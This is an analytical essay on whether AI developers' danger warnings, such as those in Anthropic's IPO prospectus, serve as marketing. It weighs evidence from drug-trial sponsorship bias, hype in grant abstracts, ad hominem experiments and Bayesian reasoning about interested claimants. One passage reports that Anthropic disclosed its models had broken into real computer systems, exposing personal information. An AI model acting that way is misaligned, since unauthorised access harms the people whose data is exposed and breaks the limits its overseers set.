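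Amodei's call in September for the industry to slow down allows a different kind of test, because it came on a known date. Economists usually measure the effect of such news by estimating how a company's shares normally move with the market, then looking for any extra movement just after the announcement. Anthropic and OpenAI had no listed shares at the time. Alphabet and SpaceX did, but a change in their prices would also reflect investors' views of internet advertising or rockets. Shares fell slightly when markets opened on Monday, September 14, and Primack (2026), in *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar*, thought it hard to separate the effect of the AI news from that of oil prices and interest rates.

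Even a clean result would be hard to interpret. Amodei described the technology as extremely powerful and asked companies to develop it more slowly. Investors could accept his description, which would make AI companies more valuable, and still sell their shares because of his request.

Primack suggests other reasons for investors to welcome the call. Slower development might reduce what Anthropic spends on computing power, which would improve its finances. He also remarks that anyone who believes Anthropic is trying to capture its regulators will probably want to buy the shares. Neither reason depends on investors being impressed by danger. Even if share prices had risen after the warnings, we would still have to find out whether investors were paying for a more powerful technology, lower costs or weaker competition.

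Analysts' comments on the sale give the marketing theory little support. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research, an investment research firm, said the more immediate question was what "model misbehavior" meant for Anthropic's ability to grow. He added in the L.A. Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) that ordinary investors who were paying attention had "every reason to question that path". David Hsu, who teaches at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking people to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that the technology's abilities could outpace safety. The historian Margaret O'Mara contrasted AI companies with those of the dotcom boom, which she said "could promise big, safe growth".

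These are the opinions of three commentators, and investors may not share them. A fund manager might privately be reassured by the danger, taking it as evidence of AI's power, and have no reason to tell a reporter. Still, critics who claim that the warnings influence investors have so far explained how this could happen but haven't shown that it did.

### The political price

If the warnings are an attempt at regulatory capture, they should make officials more willing to write rules that Anthropic likes. But *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company told investors its views on safety and its executives' statements had drawn criticism from influential political figures. The company said it might face investigations, selective enforcement, or worse treatment in government contracts and in visa decisions for its staff.

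This list has the same weakness as evidence about capture as the rest of the risk section. The section covers only what could go wrong for the company, so a company that expected new laws to ruin its competitors would have no reason to mention that there. Events outside the prospectus are more useful. President Donald Trump called the concerns of Amodei and others "a hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", and mocked Amodei as a "perfect little angel".

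The government had also acted against Anthropic months before the September warnings. In February 2026 Trump said he had directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Department of War then designated the company a "supply-chain risk". In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had violated its right to free speech by retaliating against it. But a divided appeals court panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Nolan reports that the company expects the dispute might lead customers to delay purchases or avoid its products.

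This dispute was expensive for Anthropic, but it is not a clear example of a company losing money by warning people about AI. It began when Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A company could accept or refuse those uses whether or not it believed that AI might cause human extinction. The case does show that Anthropic was willing to lose government business over limits on its models, which is some evidence that it was sincere about those particular limits.

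Anthropic could still benefit later. The Democrats will control both chambers of Congress in 2027, and investors expect them to be stricter with AI companies. If the new laws spare Anthropic and burden smaller developers, its years of advocacy may look like a good investment. But the Democrats don't always side with Anthropic. Stan reports that in October Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amodei to warn that the share sale could bring volatility and risk into the financial system.

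Anthropic told investors that it had supported political groups and spoken publicly about AI policy, and intended to continue. Political spending can be meant to protect profits or to prevent a catastrophe, so we can't infer from the spending alone which motive matters more. We could learn more from the laws Anthropic supports, especially if one had a provision that would cost Anthropic a great deal and its rivals very little. Amodei's proposal to let the government block the training of dangerous models would be costly to Anthropic, but it would bind its competitors too.

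### Whether attention to extinction crowds out present harms

The claim that warnings of extinction distract from present harms is easier to check against public records. Extinction became a common subject in the news in the spring of 2023, when prominent researchers and executives signed the open letter calling for a pause and then the one-sentence statement on extinction. If the claim is right, politicians and donors should have neglected present harms in the months that followed.

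The largest American measure of 2023, President Joe Biden's October executive order on AI, does not fit this prediction, because it covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as the dangers of advanced models. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased software, called it "quite comprehensive". The British government's summit on AI safety, held a few days later, fits the prediction better. Three of its four round tables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential danger, and the fourth dealt with democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers had said that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle present harms. Critics could fairly call that an excuse, but bias in a country's courts or banks is more of a domestic matter than the loss of control over AI.

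Donors also kept funding the critics of present systems. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League about $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. That November ten American foundations announced that they would give more than $200 million for work on present harms.

These figures can't show what would have happened without the warnings of extinction. ChatGPT had made AI famous a few months earlier, which probably increased donations for every kind of work on it. Campaigners against bias might have received even more if they hadn't had to compete with those warnings. Foundations also take months to approve a grant, so any decline might have come later. But the simplest version of the distraction theory does not match what happened in 2023.

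Anthropic's prospectus gives critics a better example, because they can compare what the company included with what it left out. Chakravorti compared it with a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with the charity Oxfam. The register covers people AI has already harmed, such as those a Dutch algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud, and Kenyan workers who had to read traumatic material to label it for a chatbot's developers. He found that Anthropic mentioned overreliance on AI once, in passing, and did not mention deskilling, the loss of ability when people let software do their work. One study in the register found that Polish doctors' skills had eroded in this way.

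Deskilling can happen when the product works as intended, and it could eventually reduce the productivity gains that customers pay for, so investors might have wanted to know more about it. Anthropic did discuss other harms to society, such as job losses and the concentration of wealth and power. It mentioned existential risk only briefly, so that subject can't have crowded out deskilling. A more likely reason for not saying more about deskilling is that lawyers write about harms that might lead to lawsuits, and few people sue over losing skills at work.

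Several outlets put extinction in their headlines, although Anthropic had also admitted that its models had broken into real computer systems. The break-ins had already exposed someone's personal information, so an editor who wanted to emphasise present harm could have led with them. But Mills and Nolan also described many other risks in the same articles. A reader who clicked because of extinction would also have learned about unauthorised access or cyberattacks, and might not have read about either under a duller headline.

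Jensen Huang has also called the fears of the leading AI companies a distraction, and said that if the companies couldn't contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". He was then running Nvidia, which stood to lose chip sales if governments acted on the warnings. Critics such as Kayser-Bril think the warnings distract from discrimination and deepfakes, which they want governments to regulate more strictly. Someone who agrees with Huang that talk of extinction is a distraction still has to decide what deserves attention instead.

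## How funding changes what researchers claim and what readers believe

Medicine has better evidence than AI on how funding affects claims. Drug companies pay for trials of their own products, governments and charities pay for similar trials, and most published reports name the funder, so researchers can compare the results. Other researchers have studied how scientists describe their work when they apply for grants, and how readers react when they learn who paid for a study. Some of these findings apply to AI better than others.

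### Drug trials and the companies that pay for them

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that each compared drug or device studies by funder. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Industry-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the sponsor's product worked. If 50 out of 100 independent studies favoured a treatment, we would expect about 64 out of 100 industry-funded ones to do so. Industry-funded studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions. The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality.

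Careless methods don't explain the gap. The reviewers compared industry-funded studies with the rest on standard signs of quality, such as whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random and kept track of them afterwards, and found no difference on most of them. Industry-funded studies did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who receives which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that industry funding brings a bias that the standard checks miss.

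*Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a physician's post on the blog of the medical journal NEJM, suggests how a company could get the result it wants from a trial that looks well made. For example, it could randomise and blind the trial properly but compare its new drug with a weak alternative. It could also leave its failed trials unpublished. Every published trial might then be sound, but together they would make the drug look better than it is. Even careful readers could not detect this selective disclosure from the published trials.

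Part of the gap has a more innocent explanation. A company that has to pay for a trial will prefer to test drugs it expects to work, so its trials should succeed more often even if nobody distorts anything. But this doesn't explain why conclusions matched results less often in industry-funded studies than in other studies, since a good drug should improve both. The evidence for this mismatch comes from only six papers, though.

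More recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry money. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded by industry alone and in 80% of those with mixed funding, so unfavourable results were about two and a half times as common with mixed funding. Both percentages are probably higher than in medicine as a whole, because doctors are more likely to cite a trial of a treatment that works. Most of the research teams had made their full trial plans available, but results favoured sponsors about as often in those trials as in the others.

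We should expect the same kind of bias in AI, because a company that announces a model can usually choose the tests, the rival models and the settings. The figure of 1.27 does not apply to AI, since it describes studies that compared a product with an alternative and reported the result in a standard form. Many AI announcements do neither, which could make the bias larger. However, a programmer can find out in an afternoon whether a model writes working code, whereas a patient can't tell whether a cholesterol drug has prevented a heart attack. That should discourage exaggeration about what current models do, but not about what AI will do to the economy in ten years.

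### Words that promise novelty

Like AI companies, scientists who apply for grants have to persuade strangers that their work is new and important. Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022), in *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts*, examined 901,717 summaries of projects funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1985 and 2020. They identified 139 adjectives that applicants often used to promote their work, including an adjective if they judged more than 30% of its uses to be promotional. They counted a use as promotional if the adjective could be deleted, or replaced with a more neutral word, without changing the information in the sentence.

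Of these 139 adjectives, 130 became more common. "Important" and "major" became rarer, perhaps because they had come to sound weak. Words that claim novelty, such as "novel", "groundbreaking" and "unprecedented", became about three times as common, and "novel" alone accounted for more than half of that increase. It is unlikely that medical research became three times as original in 35 years. By 2020, 97% of the summaries contained at least one of the adjectives, so a reader could learn almost nothing from finding one.

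Applicants may have been giving the NIH what it asked for, since it tells reviewers to score proposals on "innovation" and "significance". Millar and colleagues also could not say whether the words helped, because they had no rejected applications to compare with the successful ones. *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications* (Millar, Batalo and Budgell, 2023), a later study of about 2.4 million journal abstracts, found that 133 of the same 139 words had become more common there too, in a pattern similar to that in the applications. Millar and colleagues suggest that scientists carry the sales language of their applications into reports of their results, but both kinds of writing could also have followed the same fashion.

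*Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science* (Peng, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) examined grant applications, including rejected ones. The sample comprised 13,520 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder in Denmark, and 3,210 proposals that researchers at one American university had sent to the NIH and the National Science Foundation. The typical proposal contained about one promotional word in every hundred. At the Danish foundation, each additional promotional word per hundred was associated with 46% higher odds of funding, after the researchers allowed for the applicant's record, the type of grant and other differences. The estimated chance of success rose from 11% for the least promotional proposals to 21% for the most promotional.

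Peng and colleagues also estimated how original each Danish proposal was by checking whether its references combined earlier work in unusual ways. More promotional proposals scored higher, but promotional words were only weak evidence of originality. One more promotional word per hundred was associated with an originality score 1.4 points higher, while a typical proposal's score was about 6 points from the median. An unusual combination of references is also only a rough sign of an original idea.

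The originality score did not predict which proposals the foundation funded. Reviewers seem to have preferred proposals that sounded exciting, but not those that were unusual. If so, describing an idea as new helped a scientist more than the idea's actual novelty did, which is what critics of AI hype suspect about their own field. But many of the 139 words, such as "rigorous" and "robust", are unrelated to novelty, so we can't tell how much "novel" or "unprecedented" contributed.

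We also can't tell whether the promotional words caused the success. Better scientists may write more confidently, and adjusting for their records may not fully account for this. The researchers replaced promotional words with neutral ones and used software to rate how positive each version sounded. As expected, the original usually rated as more positive. A better experiment would send the two versions of a proposal to different reviewers.

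For AI, this research suggests that a novelty claim is slight evidence of novelty. Peng and colleagues compared only applicants who all wanted the money, so the research doesn't show how much a stake inflates such claims. Comparing Anthropic's prospectus with OpenAI's would have the same limitation. To measure the effect of the stake, we would need to know what the same scientists say about their ideas when no grant depends on it.

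### What funding does to AI research

In *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024), Thais, a researcher at Columbia University, argues that AI has attracted plenty of money from investors who expect quick returns, and that this encourages researchers to exaggerate the speed and originality of their work. Researchers caught in this "novelty trap" also have a reason to say less about safety and reliability. Thais's argument therefore supports the suspicion that money inflates claims about AI's abilities, but it predicts fewer warnings of danger, whereas the marketing theory predicts more.

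Thais supports the argument with examples rather than measurements. Baidu, a Chinese technology company, cheated on a well-known test of image recognition to advertise a better result. Amazon's sales material misrepresented how police could use its face recognition software. These cases show that AI companies sometimes mislead people for money. To know how often this happens, we would also have to count the occasions when companies described their products accurately.

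The mismatch between results and conclusions that Lundh and colleagues found in drug studies has a close parallel in AI. Thais objects when researchers say that a model understands language but have shown only that it scores well on a multiple-choice test. BERT, an early language model, did well on a test of reasoning about arguments, but researchers found that it was relying on statistical patterns in the questions. The score was accurate, but it did not show that the model could reason. Current models are far more capable than BERT, so this example is poor evidence about them. But a reader of any company's results can still ask whether the test measures the ability the company claims.

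A comparison like Cochrane's would be harder in AI because it needs a large group of researchers who don't depend on the industry. According to Thais, private money dominates the field, and many leading academics receive substantial support from technology companies. A university affiliation is therefore weak evidence of independence. Some academic respondents to the AI Impacts survey, for example, may have received grants from companies that sell AI models.

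People who work on AGI might forecast earlier dates for it than other AI researchers do, for either of two reasons. They gain if others expect AGI soon, which could influence their forecasts, and people who already expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it. Comparing forecasts that the same people made before and after they started working on AGI would help to separate these explanations, especially if people who took other jobs did not change their minds in the same way.

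We can also compare forecasts with what happened. Thais recalls that in 2015 Elon Musk called self-driving almost a solved problem, and that in 2017 Jensen Huang said his industry could achieve it "right now". Both were selling products for such cars, and both were much too optimistic. On recent progress in AI, however, the heads of the leading companies came closer to the actual outcome than the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert. The executives had a stake in both cases, so readers could not have used that stake to decide which forecast to believe.

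### Doctors who learn who paid

Readers can make mistakes about funding too. *When Do Doctors Discount Clinical Trial Results?* (Darrow, 2012) describes an experiment in which Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues asked 269 physicians to judge summaries of imaginary trials of imaginary drugs. The researchers varied how rigorous each trial was and randomly varied the funding note, which named a drug company, named the NIH or was missing. In the company version, the lead author also had financial ties to the company, according to NEJM Clinician.

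The physicians had more confidence in the rigorous trials, but they trusted industry-funded trials less at every level of rigour. Their odds of being willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when the NIH had. Part of that difference may be extra trust in the NIH, whose trials inspired more confidence than trials that didn't mention funding.

This worried Kesselheim and colleagues, who thought a trial's rigour should mainly decide how far doctors believe it. If doctors ignore a large, careful trial because a company paid for it, patients may miss a treatment that works. The physician who wrote for NEJM defended the sceptics, arguing that a short summary can't show all the choices that went into a trial and that doctors had learned from several drugs how companies use those choices. The Cochrane review supports this defence, since it found a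 bias that the usual signs of rigour don't reveal. But we can't determine from the experiment whether the physicians discounted too much, because imaginary drugs have no true effect to compare with their judgements.

One weakness of the experiment, which NEJM mentions, is that the participants knew the trials were invented and that the researchers were studying the effect of funding disclosures. Some may have paid more attention to the funding than they would at work, or wanted to appear sceptical.

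Two later experiments, whose purpose was hidden from participants, found little effect. Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, gave 354 French general practitioners summaries of real industry-funded trials and asked them to rate their confidence in the conclusions from 0 to 10. Naming the company raised the average by 0.2 points. Naming both the company and the trial authors' financial ties to industry lowered it by 0.4. Chance could explain either change. But the experimenters had planned only to detect a large effect, and their results are compatible with a drop of about a point.

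In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019) showed 395 Dutch psychiatrists a summary of a made-up trial of a made-up drug. The psychiatrists rated the trial's credibility 4.64 out of 10 if the summary disclosed industry funding and 4.76 if it didn't, which is no real difference. Yet the same psychiatrists strongly agreed that a drug company can influence a study's results, a sensible belief that they did not apply to this trial. They also rated the trial less credible if the new drug had beaten the old one.

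Other experiments had results similar to Kesselheim's. Lacasse and Leo (2011), in *Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility*, found that hospital clinicians rated a study of an antidepressant about 31% less credible if its lead researcher had disclosed several conflicts of interest. *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* mentions earlier experiments in which disclosure reduced trust, and one in which larger conflicts reduced it more. So readers sometimes discount sound evidence because of its funder, but not reliably.

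How prominently the funding was disclosed could explain much of the disagreement. The French and Dutch summaries named the funder at the bottom, where a busy doctor might skip it, while Kesselheim's participants knew that funding was the subject. None of these experiments tested that explanation directly. If it is right, readers of AI news will react differently to the same stake depending on where they learn of it. NPR disclosed at the end of its report on Anthropic's share sale that the company gives it money, and this evidence suggests that many readers made no allowance for it. Readers are more likely to notice the stake in a column that opens by accusing Anthropic of selling fear.

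### Attacks on a scientist's motives

Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) tested accusations of this kind in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*. They asked 439 American college students, and then 199 adults from across the United States, how far they agreed with a series of invented or obscure scientific claims. One was that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Some of the claims were followed by an attack, for example that the scientist had used no control group, had been a paid consultant to the powder's maker for more than eight years, or had once faked data in a different study.

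A flaw in the evidence reduced agreement no more than a conflict of interest did, although the researchers had expected the flaw to have the larger effect. The table gives the average fall in agreement on a six-point scale.

| What participants learned | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a serious flaw | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The scientist had a conflict of interest | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| The scientist faked data in this study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
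| The scientist faked data in an earlier study | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Other researchers thought the scientist sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| The scientist's degree came from a weak university | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The differences among the first four rows are small enough to be due to chance, so people who heard only that a scientist had a financial tie lost about as much confidence as people who heard that the scientist had invented the data. People hardly cared whether the scientist was sloppy, although a careless researcher can easily be wrong.

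These participants had never heard of most of the claims and could not look at the studies, so they had nothing else to judge by. Many people have used a chatbot and already have opinions about AI, so an accusation about Anthropic's motives will probably change their minds less when the claim is about what Claude can do now. When the claim is about extinction or the economy of 2035, they have little more to judge by than the participants did, and the accusation may sway them as much as it did in the experiment.

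Questioning someone's motives takes much less work than finding a flaw in their claim. A critic needs technical skill, time and access to an AI system to show that Anthropic has misjudged its abilities, but only the share price to show that Anthropic profits from the claim. Anthropic's defenders can question Ng's or Huang's motives just as easily. If questioning motives persuades readers as well as finding a flaw does, we should expect to hear far more about motives than about evidence, even from critics who have good evidence.

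Opponents of vaccines often make such accusations. Barnes and colleagues cite research finding that 91% of anti-vaccine websites allege conflicts of interest in medicine. Vaccines work, even though their makers do profit from them.

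## When a claimant's interest should lower belief

People who argue about motives tend to follow one of two simple rules, and both have problems when applied to claims about AI. The first is to ignore anyone who profits from being believed, which would leave hardly anyone to ask. The second is to judge only the argument, regardless of who profits. That works only if we understand the argument and know that the speaker has left out nothing important, and few readers of an AI company's announcement are in that position.

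A claimant's interest matters much more when we have to take the claimant's word than when we can check the claim. But an interested party can often choose which checks we see.

### Attacks on a speaker's motives

Logic textbooks use *ad hominem* to mean attacking a speaker instead of answering the speaker's argument, and they usually treat it as a fallacy. Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, describes the textbooks' "circumstantial" variety, which alleges that self-interest or dogmatic bias lies behind what someone says. Douglas Walton used "circumstantial" for a charge of inconsistency, as when a child answers a parent's warning about smoking with "You smoke yourself". Krabbe and Walton (1993), in *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, put accusations about what a speaker has to gain in a separate class, the bias type.

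Newport accuses Anthropic of inconsistency when he says it should stop building something it thinks might cause a catastrophe, while Ng accuses AI companies of bias when he says that warnings impress investors.

When a parent who smokes tells her child not to, the child may object that she smokes herself. Walton (2010) argues in *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme* that whether the child commits a fallacy depends on what he concludes. He would be wrong to dismiss her argument as worthless, because her habit has no bearing on evidence she might have shown him, such as pictures of diseased lungs. But he has a point if he only doubts her sincerity. She can reply that she has tried hard to stop and that nicotine is addictive, which explains the inconsistency and gives him another reason not to start. Newport's complaint likewise bears only on Anthropic's sincerity.

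Krabbe and Walton illustrate the bias type with an imagined argument about acid rain. Wilma says reports exaggerate the problem, and Bob points out that she is a director of a coal company. They think Bob is right to raise this, especially if Wilma had kept quiet about it. But if she had called acid rain a serious problem, he could have accused her of hypocrisy for helping to run a company that causes it. Anthropic is in a similar position. When it warns about AI, critics call the warning doom marketing, and if it said AI was safe, they would point out that it sells AI.

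Krabbe and Walton solve this by letting Bob's accusation put a burden on Wilma that she can meet. She might admit that people would expect a coal company director to play the problem down, and then cite an independent agency that investigated and agreed with her. Bob would then have to answer the agency's findings. If he insisted instead that nothing a coal director says could ever count, he would be "poisoning the well", and no evidence could help her.

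To judge an *ad hominem* attack, it helps to know whether the speaker has given an argument. *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?* points out that doubting a statement made on someone's word is a response to a statement, not to an argument. If a company says that its model is too dangerous to release and gives no details, it is asking for trust, so its stake is relevant. If the company publishes a flaw in a web browser with instructions for reproducing it, its stake doesn't affect whether the instructions work.

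### Choosing between experts

Most people can't follow the technical arguments about AI, so they have to decide whom to trust. In the philosophy paper *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the opinions of other experts, their credentials and ratings, their interests and biases, and their track records.

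Goldman thinks a layperson can legitimately prefer one expert to another because of their interests if the layperson has excellent evidence that one is biased, no such evidence about the other, and no other reason to trust either of them more. He cites a 1999 study of reports on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofits but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader who knew only who sponsored each report would have good reason to prefer a nonprofit's.

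These conditions seldom hold in the dispute about AI. Jensen Huang and Nate Soares both have stakes in what the public believes about AI's dangers. Huang's is worth far more money, but as we saw, the amount of money at stake is a poor guide to how strongly it influences someone. We also usually have other reasons to trust one speaker more, such as a better record of predictions or a result that others have reproduced.

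Even people who can't follow an argument can learn something from a debate. Goldman thinks an expert probably knows more than her opponent if she answers every point he makes and he never answers hers. But Goldman warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can look better informed than they are. This warning applies to AI companies and campaign groups, which choose their best speakers for public debates.

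Goldman thinks a bias shared by a whole field is harder to detect than one expert's financial interest. Researchers who compete with other fields for money might habitually exaggerate how strong their evidence is, especially to outsiders. A layperson who asked another expert in the field for a second opinion would hear the same exaggeration. Critics suspect AI safety researchers of this, and it could equally happen among engineers who build AI models.

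### How much a claim should change belief

Suppose a developer announces that its new model can find serious flaws in widely used software without human help. Before hearing this, a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the model can do this. This example uses hypothetical numbers to show how a developer's stake affects how strongly its claim counts as evidence.

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, determines how much evidence should change a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds. A 20% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, and the rule is:

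odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a disinterested expert would make this claim 80% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 8, so the odds rise from 0.25 (a probability of 20%) to 2 (67%). A developer with shares to sell would make the claim more readily in both cases, say 95% of the time if it were true and 70% if it were false. The likelihood ratio is then 1.36, and the probability rises from 20% to only 25%.

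Counting cases confirms this. Out of 100 such models, 20 have the ability and 80 don't. Disinterested experts would say that 16 of the 20 and 8 of the 80 have it, so 16 of their 24 claims would be right. The developers would say that 19 of the 20 and 56 of the 80 have it, so 19 of their 75 claims would be right.

The table adds what the reader should think if the developer does not make the claim, or if outsiders test the model.

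| Evidence | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A disinterested expert makes the claim | 80% | 10% | 8 | 67% |
| The developer makes the claim | 95% | 70% | 1.36 | 25% |
| The developer does not make the claim | 5% | 30% | 0.17 | 4% |
| The model passes an independent check | 90% | 5% | 18 | 82% |
| The model fails an independent check | 10% | 95% | 0.11 | 3% |

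The developer's stake means that its claim provides almost no evidence that the claim is true, but the stake doesn't make it evidence that the claim is false. Even if the developer would have made the claim whether or not it was true, a reader who thought it 20% likely before hearing it should still think it 20% likely. To justify a lower figure, we would need a reason to think that the developer is more likely to make such claims when they are false than when they are true, and a stake alone doesn't give us that reason.

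We learn much more when the developer doesn't make the claim than when it does, because a company that gains from boasting about an ability will nearly always boast if it can. A claim against interest is persuasive for the same reason. If the developer admits that its model can't find software flaws, it is giving up an advantage it would normally take.

The result depends mostly on how often the developer would make the claim if it were false. Lowering that figure from 70% to 30% raises the reader's belief to 44%. We don't know the true figure for AI companies, and it probably varies with the kind of statement. Nearly every grant summary contained promotional adjectives by 2020, so the likelihood ratio for those adjectives must be close to 1.

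Whether warnings benefit an AI developer is disputed, and the answer affects how likely we should think it is to warn when there is no danger. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, and its developer warns that it is. If warnings attract investors, the developer might warn 95% of the time if the danger were real and 70% if it were not, so the reader's belief should rise only to 25%. But if warnings drive away customers and political allies, the developer might warn 60% of the time if the danger were real and 5% if it were not, so the reader's belief should rise to 75%. The evidence from Anthropic's share sale doesn't show which case is closer to the truth, so we can't use it to decide how much Anthropic's warnings should change a reader's belief.

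Often several interested parties say the same thing. If five developers reached the same conclusion separately, and each claim had a likelihood ratio of 1.36, the reader's belief would rise from 20% to 54%. But Goldman shows that a second speaker adds nothing if he is just as likely to agree with the first whether the first is right or wrong. His extreme case is a guru whose slavish followers agree with whatever he says. Followers who agreed only 80% of the time would add nothing either, as long as that rate was the same whether the guru was right or wrong. If the other four developers were only repeating the first, the reader's belief should rise only to 25%.

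This applies equally to safety researchers who all learned to fear AI from the same few writers. Their views can still count separately if they tested the arguments they learned. Goldman thinks a person who listens to someone else's reasons, looks for objections and finds good answers adds evidence, because that person might have noticed a mistake.

### When the evidence makes the claimant irrelevant

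In the example, a passed check raises the reader's belief from 20% to 82%, and the calculation doesn't include who made the claim. *Argument Screens Off Authority* (Yudkowsky, 2007) explains when it is right to leave the claimant out.

He imagines a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent who each make a surprising statement about rocks. If we have only their word, we should believe the geologist far more. Now suppose both give full technical arguments of equal quality, with references that turn out to be correct. If we can follow the arguments, the geologist's advantage nearly disappears. We trusted him because experts tend to have good evidence for what they believe, and now we can see the evidence.

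In probability theory, one piece of evidence *screens off* another when it makes the other uninformative. Yudkowsky's example is a sprinkler that runs during 10% of the night and makes the pavement slippery 90% of the time that it is running. If we know only that it is night, there is a 9% chance that the pavement is slippery. If we know that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90%, and learning that it is also night changes nothing, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler. In the same way, he writes:

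P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

Once we know the argument, an expert's support for it doesn't change the probability that the conclusion is true. The expert's stake then doesn't matter either, since it affects only how much evidence their support provides.

The result is exact only if the claimant knows nothing relevant beyond what we have seen. A developer that has used its model for months may know things that a single check doesn't reveal. If its claim is separate evidence, the passed check and the claim together raise the reader's belief to 86%, while the check and a disinterested expert's claim would raise it to 97%. The developer's stake then makes a difference of about 11 percentage points, compared with about 41 without the check.

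Yudkowsky accepts that we can never ignore authority completely. Good authorities are more likely to know about any evidence against a claim, and some steps in an argument depend on intuitions that took decades to develop. A reader named Robin commented that full technical arguments are rare outside a few fields, and that the arguments people present are often a small fraction of what convinced them. Another reader wrote in 2024 that popular cranks often beat experts in debate, partly because audiences wrongly believe they can follow the argument. A single flaw can ruin an argument, and people who understand only part of the argument may miss it.

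Many readers of AI news are in this position, so even when a company gives an argument, its stake is still a reason for them to believe its claim less. An independent check is more useful to them than an argument because they don't have to follow the reasoning, only to know that someone competent ran the test and would have reported a failure.

If we depend on a speaker's description of the evidence, the speaker's reliability still matters, and it matters most when the evidence sounds strong. Hahn, Harris and Corner found in two experiments, reported in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, that the effects of an argument's quality and its source's reliability multiply. We should therefore believe a company much less when it only summarises an impressive internal test than when it lets others run the same test.

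### Showing only the best result

An interested party may also withhold contrary evidence, a practice that makes drug trials hard to interpret. Suppose the developer runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of passing a model that lacks the ability being tested, and announces only the best result. If the model lacks the ability, the chance that it fails all 20 tests is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the developer will have at least one pass to announce about 64% of the time.

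A model that has the ability will almost certainly pass at least one of the tests. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1 divided by 0.64, or 1.6, compared with 18 for a single test. The reader's belief should rise from 20% to 28%, not to 82%, so this pass is hardly stronger evidence than the developer's word. This is true even though nobody has lied and the test the model passed may have been a good one.

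| Tests the developer ran | Chance of at least one pass if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief after seeing one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 18 | 82% |
| 5 | 23% | 4.4 | 52% |
| 10 | 40% | 2.5 | 38% |
| 20 | 64% | 1.6 | 28% |
| 100 | 99% | 1.0 | 20% |

If the developer showed all 20 results, the problem would disappear. A model with the ability should pass about 18 of the 20 tests, so a reader who saw one pass and 19 failures could be practically certain that the claim was false.

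Readers seldom know how many tests a company ran. Suppose a reader thinks the developer is equally likely to have run one test or 20, and would announce any pass. After seeing a pass, the reader should give the claim a 41% probability, which is closer to the 28% that applies if the developer ran 20 tests than to the 82% that applies if it ran one. Developers that run 20 tests get a pass to announce far more often, so they produce most of the false passes.

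The 64% figure assumes that the tests are independent, but tests of the same model often aren't. For example, if some of the questions leaked into the model's training data, it may wrongly pass several tests for the same reason. Fewer bad models would then pass at least one of the 20 tests, but passing several would also be weaker evidence that a model is good.

A developer can prevent the suspicion that it reports only favorable results by announcing its tests before running them and then publishing every result. It can also give the model to outsiders who will publish whatever they find. When a model passes a test, we can disregard the developer's interest only if the developer could not have hidden a failure.

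### Talk that costs nothing

So far the reader has guessed how often an interested party would make a false claim, but economists have tried to derive this from the interests of the claimant and the listener. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled a well-informed sender who gives a message to a receiver, whose decision then affects them both. Economists call the message *cheap talk* if the receiver can't verify it and the sender can lie without penalty.

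Suppose a model's ability is a number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The developer knows the number and wants investors to think it is 10 points higher. If investors believed exact reports, the developer would add 10 points. Investors who realised this would subtract 10, so the developer would add 20, and soon investors could learn nothing from an exact report.

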